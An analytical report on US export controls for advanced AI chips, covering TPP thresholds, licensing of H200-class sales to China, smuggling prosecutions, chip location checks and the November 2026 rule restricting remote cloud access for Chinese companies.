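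The stricter part of the category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, and for the H100 it is about 19. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside the category if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, is above that threshold with a TPP of about 5,285, which is why it appears in smuggling cases.

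### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections between chips but almost the same computing power for AI.

A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added performance density, so that Chinese buyers could not combine many smaller chips instead. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* describes two other changes from that month. The department extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though officials would normally approve sales to those not under a US arms embargo. It also introduced the headquarters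 test, which applies to the buyer's ultimate parent as well as the buyer, to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. A lower band of the category, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, so the H20 fell just below it. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 through an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for specified items. That August the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

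The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, and then relaxed the requirement according to three tiers of countries:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. Companies there could receive chips without a licence, but only if their ultimate parent also had its headquarters in the top tier.
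- The middle tier held most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and the other 17 EU members. Each country had a default quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. A single buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under a separate exception.
- China and the other restricted countries formed the bottom tier, where officials would presume denial.

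The US chip industry's association, SIA (2025), objected that the quotas covered a huge range of mainstream products, whatever their use or the size of the cluster. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, so a cloud company in Warsaw would have faced a limit that its competitor in Berlin did not. After protests from industry and allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, during which lawyers were unsure which parts still mattered, because some parts had restated older guidance.

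### H200-class chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the case-by-case policy of 15 January 2026 to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read its memory, and it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model.

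| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no |

*TPP calculated from the makers' published speeds.*

AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent below the total processing performance (TPP) ceiling, and the rule names it as an example, so officials very likely set the ceiling with that chip in mind.

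A chip below the ceilings still needs a licence, and the applicant has to meet several conditions before officials will consider the case on its merits:

- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- No military or weapons user may receive the chips or use them remotely.
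- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other named places.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples on American soil.

The volume cap and the supply condition protect American customers more than they restrain the Chinese army. The laboratory checks that a chip is no faster than the applicant described, but its certificate does not help predict who will use the chip.

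The text of the rule contains no 25 percent charge, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists one as a condition. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Instead, Trump proclaimed a 25 percent import tariff on chips of this class the day before the rule took effect. The tariff exempts chips that stay in the United States for uses such as data centres. It applies to H200s sold to China because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the testing condition requires them to pass through the United States on the way.

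On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licensing records public. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of those chips, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

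Those four companies, which account for 31 percent of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but according to Business Today only Tencent was on it when officials approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February and then withdrawn them, and it did not formally relist them until June. This timing weakens critics' claim that the listings prove the review was careless. Alibaba also got less than a tenth of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted.

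Far fewer chips reached China than US officials approved. About ten companies had clearance by May but none had received an H200, and in July a Commerce official said very few had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In the three months to October, Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China, or about 89,000 chips at an assumed price of $27,000 each. That is about a tenth of the 879,000 approved for both makers. In November Nvidia said it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

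### The headquarters test in three cases

The guidance of 31 May 2026 on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms was predictable from the 2023 rule, but the headquarters test is harder to apply to other kinds of owner. Malaysia is a useful test case because many companies there run data centres for foreign customers.

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor is wholly owned by a Shenzhen group. The company is Malaysian in law, but every advanced chip it buys needs a US licence. Under the January 2026 policy, officials would presume denial even for an H200, although they would consider the same chip case by case if the parent imported it into China. This looks backwards if the aim is to prevent Chinese access to computing power, though chips sent to a subsidiary abroad would not be subject to the new testing and volume conditions. The difference may no longer apply, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim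 Final Rule* (2026) summarises the review policy since November as case by case for lower-performance chips going to China or to entities headquartered there.

Now suppose Malaysian founders own 70 percent of the company and a Chinese investor owns 30 percent. A minority shareholder is not normally a parent, so the company passes. That is less certain if the investor can appoint most of the directors or veto the budget. Under the November rule, exporters should find out whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as a broad view of "ultimate parent" that includes control. A fixed ownership threshold would be easier to apply, but investors would arrange their holdings to stay just below it.

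The third company is a shell with a rented office in Kuala Lumpur, a local director and no Chinese shareholder. It buys servers with money from a firm in Beijing. It formally passes the headquarters test, but the Commerce Department relies on an older rule that requires a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters. In the preamble to the November rule, the department says these words have always covered purchases on a Chinese company's behalf, including indirect ones. According to Holland & Knight, the department also applies them to a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and has told anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

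Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the department's claims about past deployments contestable. Many data-centre operators had understood that they could buy chips for their own sites and rent them to Chinese customers, and the department could have stated its broad reading sooner if it had always held it. The reading makes sense as a rule for the future, though, because a test that looked only at registered shareholders would catch only buyers who disclosed their real owners. But it requires sellers to find out who is funding an order, which is difficult.

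### Five countries, or six

The rule of 19 November 2026 repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. It also requires a licence for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The main change for physical shipments is that advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files reports. The rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

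This makes the headquarters test less decisive where ownership is hardest to see. Before November, the Malaysian company with the 30 percent Chinese investor needed no licence if it passed the test. It now needs one even if it passes, and officials can look into its ownership before the chips leave. They will decide case by case, considering how well the destination's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with US enforcement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. The requirement burdens every buyer in the five countries, including universities and local firms with no connection to China.

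The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Department also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. That threat may matter more than the licences to Malaysia or Thailand, which sell a lot of electronics to the United States.

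Some law firms also list the United Arab Emirates. Exports of these chips to the Emirates had needed licences since 2023, when the country was covered as part of a wider group, but in July 2026 a separate rule gave it more favourable treatment under US export controls. The November rule returned to the older country groups and named the Emirates alongside them, apparently so that the July change would not remove the licence requirement altogether. Holland & Knight therefore count the Emirates among the new destinations, with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved companies. But officials presume approval for the Emirates, whereas the other five countries get no presumption either way, so "five" is a fair count of those the US government singled out over diversion.

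### Foundries and chip designers

Chinese companies can also design their own chips and have a foreign foundry make them. In October 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had reportedly made the part for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. A foundry can't reliably determine where a finished chip will end up from the circuit layout and the customer's name.

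The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry had to presume that any logic chip made with advanced processes was a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, and so needed a licence wherever an H100 would. The foundry could overcome the presumption if the US government had approved the chip's designer or the designer qualified as authorised. It could also do so if it or an approved packaging company attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor would normally fall below that limit, while an H100 has 80 billion.

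Since 19 November 2026, a designer has not been able to rely on the transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, another country on the older control lists or one of the five new countries. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status, even for an ordinary chip. Foundries and packagers also need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer has neither status.

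The change also affects countries not suspected of supplying Huawei. A designer can qualify as authorised only if its headquarters is in Taiwan or in a country in one of two groups made up mostly of US allies. Holland & Knight note that Israel is in neither group, and expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips who do not yet have approval. The US government now effectively has a say over which designers can have advanced AI chips made at foreign foundries, even if those designers have no American owners.

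### What is known of diversion

Nobody has counted the chips that reach China illegally, and the estimates rely on different methods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is probably only a rough guide. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20, which would be around 33,000 chips at $30,000 each. Contracts are better evidence than guesses about a whole market, but smugglers resell to one another, so the same chip can appear in more than one contract.

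Prosecutions give a firmer minimum. According to the Department of Justice (2026), US prosecutors charged 17 people in six investigations between the start of the second Trump administration and November 2026, over chips worth billions of dollars. The methods are fairly simple. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, describes an August 2025 case in which prosecutors accused two Chinese nationals in California of sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In a Texas case that became public in December 2025, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company. The indictment alleges that the company used false paperwork to move more than $300 million of servers to China.

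The investigators reconstructed these cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips were gone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same weakness in the design of the controls, which depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold but provide no way to do so.

The Megaspeed case is harder to classify. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that the company grew out of a Singapore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state-backed investors. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia products and placed them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where US officials suspected that they served Chinese customers. Nvidia said that Megaspeed's owners were based outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders, according to a New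 York Times report cited in Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*.

If Nvidia was right, Megaspeed's ownership passed the headquarters test. Renting computing power to Chinese firms was not necessarily illegal at the time either. It would be a serious breach if Megaspeed bought the chips on behalf of a Chinese company, as the shell in Kuala Lumpur did, or if it sent some of them on to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips.

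The US government was slow to resolve the matter. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore began its own inquiry into possible false declarations about servers, according to Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records that May. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The law firm DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Justice departments' joint statement in mid-November 2026 still announced no charges.

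By then the case had become a political scandal. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that US officials disagreed about whether Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had worked for Chinese intelligence. Her alleged role is a separate question from where the chips went.

That same week Trump authorised a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips. It was the third such authorisation of 2026, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled the effort, according to Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid damaging relations with China. The November rule followed within days, and the Commerce Department said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The delays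 probably had more to do with trade diplomacy than with gaps in the law, since the department could already require a licence for a named company.

### Chips that report their location

If a chip could prove where it was, an investigator would not have to wait for the paperwork. The most practical method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes t seconds,

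greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive any sooner than that.

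Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would require some form of location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had built its own location software by December 2025, but customers could choose whether to install it. *5G CATS* proposes authorising chips over 5G telephone networks.

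Nvidia objects to built-in controls because any remote function in a chip gives hackers something to attack. That is a stronger argument against a remote off switch than against a signed reply to a message. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about hidden tracking in the H20 in July 2025, and other buyers may also prefer a chip that does not report to a foreign government. If a smuggler extracts the secret key, a small device in Malaysia can send replies in place of a chip in China. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, so officials would also have to decide how long an innocent customer's chip may go without replying.

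A location check would have helped against the schemes in California and Texas, where the accused physically moved the chips. It would not stop a company in Beijing from remotely using chips that are lawfully located in Johor.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese demand is good evidence that the controls hurt China. The applications covered 3.4 million chips, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Chinese companies would be unlikely to want so many if Chinese factories could supply enough comparable chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export control, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's after technical failures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about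 75 percent of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent, though its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the total.

The sceptics' best evidence is the Chinese models themselves. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model of January 2025, on 2,048 H800s, and R1 came close to the best American models of the time. Akimitsu's sample for 2025 contains more frontier models from Chinese organisations than from American ones, although the count is weak evidence of how good the best ones are. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, which is a small gap if the aim was to keep China from building advanced AI.

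Sceptics also argue that the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, which left the market to Huawei and its domestic rivals. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026. But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and it also helped Huawei by ordering state-funded data centres to avoid foreign chips. The controls probably sped up a change that was already under way, but nobody has shown by how much.

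Supporters and critics of the export controls can both cite DeepSeek as evidence. The H800 was legal because of a gap in the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's V3 model shows what a good team could do with chips that the US government later banned. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which was one of the gaps the November 2026 rule was meant to close. The record since 2022 therefore shows the effect of controls that had gaps, and tighter controls might have a larger effect. Any effect is also delayed, because companies keep using chips they bought years earlier.

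American developers also had more money and an earlier start, so it is unclear how much of the seven-month gap the controls caused. There is stronger evidence that the controls affected the quantity of computing power than that they affected the quality of the best models. A developer short of chips can concentrate them on one important training run, but then has fewer for experiments and serving customers.

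The US government's licensing decisions may matter more than smuggling for the quantity of chips supplied. By May 2026 the government had approved 879,868 chips, more than six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide nearly twice the computing power of the 600,000 chips Huawei planned to make in 2026.

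## Cloud compute: when renting chips counts as exporting them

A Chinese company that cannot import H100s can pay to use them in someone else's data centre in Johor or Frankfurt. It sends a program and data over the internet, the chips do the calculations, and it downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. This is called remote access. No hardware crosses a border during the rental, so it is not obvious what an export licence would cover.

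For many years the US Commerce Department held that renting out computing power required no export license. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took that position in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), in a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any item to the user. BIS treated hosted software the same way, so a foreign customer could run a program on an American server as long as they could not download the code.

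This made sense when people mostly rented servers to run websites and business software. It fits AI training less well, because a developer mainly wants the trained model and can produce one just as well by renting chips for a few months as by owning them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), after the US government tightened its controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

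The US government responded with its rule of 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

### How section 744.24 works

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" of a current or planned rental that gives companies from a restricted country the use of more than 12 million aggregate TPP, whether directly or through someone else. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the covered chips in a group. The restricted countries are Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The headquarters test determines which companies count as coming from a restricted country. The section also applies to data centres in allied countries, and WilmerHale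 note that it has no exception for those run by American companies.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks and be able to produce them for officials. Those checks must cover indirect owners, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the regulations presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

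The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted-country customers can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it. But the section refers to "companies" in the plural, so 400 H100s rented to Alibaba and 400 to Tencent at the same site would probably exceed the threshold together. Officials also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites connected physically or digitally to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

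Data centres often find customers after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts renting more than the threshold to restricted-country companies, the rule treats the change of use as an in-country transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original shipment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. Building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the licence requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

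Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every year or two. On 23 November, the Commerce Department showed that it could act on such a threat when it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US items (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies but does not get a licence within the 90 days.

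Officials will decide applications case by case, but the criteria are unclear. By contrast, they still presume denial for most direct sales to companies from restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As written, the rules therefore give a Chinese company a better chance of renting Nvidia's B200s abroad than of buying them.

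The section has a notable exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies run on large numbers of chips to choose which product or video to show next. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" such items, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

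The exception is hard to police, because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Operators may also be unable to rely on it. Katten point out that the rule's preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requires a licence, which seems to contradict the exception.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the threshold is

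12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without needing a licence under section 744.24. The limit is lower for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

*Approximate figures from National Law Review.*

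Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, and four of these racks exceed the threshold. 758 H100s cost about $23 million at $30,000 each, and draw roughly one megawatt with cooling. BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

The largest training clusters far exceed the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI began training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024, about 132 times the threshold, and developers have built larger clusters since. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold.

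TPP measures how fast chips can work, and the threshold doesn't limit how long a company can rent them. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company renting 757 H100s could use that many chip-hours in about five months without crossing the threshold. V3 was close to the frontier at the end of 2024 but is well behind it now. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size several governments have used to identify the largest models, would take the same 757 chips more than ten years at 40 percent of their peak speed.

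The threshold is therefore much lower than it needs to be to prevent frontier training. It also affects many smaller uses, such as adapting an existing model or serving a popular app. It looks strict, too, compared with the 150,000 chips the US government had approved for sale to Tencent by May 2026. If those were all H200s, they would be almost 200 times the amount a foreign data centre may rent to Tencent without a licence.

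### Three cases

Suppose a cloud company has two data centres in Norway, and each rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, below the threshold, but their combined 22.2 million is above it. The company needs a licence if the sites are linked. An ordinary internet connection is probably not enough, because the definition requires the sites to work as a unified whole. But many cloud companies run their sites that way, copying data and moving work between them so that a failure at one site does not interrupt the service.

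The company could avoid the requirement by splitting the chips it runs for Chinese customers into two separate pools. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider a similar split. If the pools are really separate, this also serves part of the rule's purpose, because two unconnected pools are less useful for training one large model.

In the second case, a cloud company in Frankfurt rents 1,000 H100s to a Dutch reseller, which rents them to the German subsidiary of a Shenzhen group. This needs a licence because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, access through an intermediary counts, and 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP. If the chips are already in Frankfurt, the cloud company has to apply, even though its only contract is with the Dutch reseller. It would have some defence if the reseller had lied about the customer, but a poor one if it had never asked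 who the customer was.

A smaller rental can also fall under section 744.23, the older rule on chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Commerce Department also applies this rule when such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. If the subsidiary rented 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s, it would be far below the new threshold but would have 60 percent of the capacity, so on the department's reading the chips would have needed a licence. Neither section would restrict the same rental in a data centre with 50,000 chips.

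The third case involves a Canadian AI company that rents 2,000 H100s in Sweden to train a model under contract for a Chinese carmaker. The Canadian company may use the chips for its own work, but this arrangement needs a licence because section 744.24 covers access provided "to or for" a restricted-country company. The preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, expressly includes a permitted customer that trains models for such a company. Without this provision, Chinese companies could avoid the restriction by hiring foreign contractors.

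The preamble goes further and includes a permitted customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (SI is the US government's new term for AI, and D:5 is the list of arms-embargoed countries). Read literally, this would cover the Canadian company if it trained a model for its own business and later sold a copy to the carmaker. It might even cover an open-weight model that anyone in China can download. A narrower reading is probably better, because chips are not obviously used "for" a buyer who appears only after training ends. The literal reading would also restore, through chip rentals, part of the export control on model weights that the November rule repealed.

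### Does the Commerce Department have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, but does not mention remote access. WilmerHale argues that the November rule appears to extend the department's authority to a service, possibly one that a foreign company provides from a foreign data centre.

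The department's lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act supports this objection. The bill would authorise the department to regulate remote access alongside exports and transfers, issue licences for it and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law. The department would have had less need for the bill if it already had the power, but agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have, to make them easier to defend in court.

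The main reply is that the rule governs the use of hardware already under export control. Section 744.24 is an end-use control, like the long-standing rules on ordinary products bound for a weapons programme. The supplier needs a licence to ship a chip when it knows of a particular use. On this view, the 2009 advice can still be right about the service, because the customer receives no controlled item, but shipping the chips to the data centre is still an export.

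This reply is strong for new shipments. It also works fairly well when an operator changes the use of chips it already has, because the 2018 act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. But a judge would have to accept that taking on a new cloud customer changes the "end use" of a chip that stays in the same rack and does the same kind of calculation.

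The reply is weakest for the 90-day deadline, because a data centre that served Chinese customers before November and still serves them has not exported anything or changed how its chips are used. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. The government can still refuse such a data centre new chips, and that threat may be enough to make it comply even without a clear prohibition.

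A separate dispute concerns the Commerce Department's claim that section 744.23 has always covered some rentals. The claim does not strictly contradict the 2009 advice, since the older section also concerns the shipment of chips. But Wiley's lawyers write that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. Both statements support the data-centre operators who had read the rules the same way.

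Companies may find it hard to get a ruling, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual procedure for challenging agency rules in court. Congress may settle the question for future cases before a court does. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported on 4 December that the key lawmakers had approved adding the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

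### Identifying customers and reporting large training runs

A government can also require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, much as a bank does before opening an account, and to report the largest training runs. The customer has to pass this know-your-customer check but does not need a licence.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under which American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. President Biden's order of October 2023 provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in a single data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That speed requires about 100,000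 H100s, so the proposal targeted a much larger scale than section 744.24.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal stalled. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The sponsors said American companies needed legal clarity before they could do so, which suggests that these companies still had no general legal duty to report.

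The lack of such a duty matters most inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover them. A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence could in principle rent them in Virginia without one. Older rules still forbid American providers from knowingly supporting weapons programmes or certain foreign intelligence services, but they do not cover ordinary commercial training. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would at least have learned of such rentals.

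Laws elsewhere mostly put the duty on the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated cloud companies directly by making operators of large computing clusters check customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the narrower law he signed in 2025 applies to developers. A developer knows more than its cloud provider about what it is training, but when the developer does the reporting, the authorities depend on the honesty of the company they want to monitor.

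For a time the US government also offered to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported in October 2024 that operators might have to give officials detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host government would have to provide assurances. The scheme would have given officials much of the customer information they now expect chip suppliers to collect, but the November 2026 rule abolished it.

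Identification rules burden legitimate customers less than licensing does, and they can reveal misuse by people of any nationality. But reporting misuse does not stop it, and officials may receive the report after training has begun. Licensing can prevent the rental, but only if the supplier or operator knows who is behind the account. Without reliable identification, a licensing rule will mostly catch customers who are honest about their owners.

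### Cost, privacy and split work

Checking customers is a heavier burden for small operators than for hyperscalers. Katten advises operators to screen their customers' owners, ask what each customer will use the chips for, write audit and termination rights into contracts, and track the computing power that each customer group uses across linked sites. It also advises lenders to do their own export-control checks before financing a data centre. Hyperscalers already have staff for this work, but a small company with $23 million of chips may find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers who would have stayed below the threshold.

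Privacy is a stronger objection to some parts of the rule than to others. An operator can check ownership and count chips without looking at a customer's data, and it already keeps usage records for billing. But to find out whether a permitted customer is training a model for a Chinese company, or whether a recommender system also generates text, it would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the work. Few customers would accept inspection, because their code and training data are often their most valuable secrets. European operators must also comply with data protection law when they pass the names of individual owners to an American supplier. That supplier may be a competitor, since Google both makes AI chips and rents them out.

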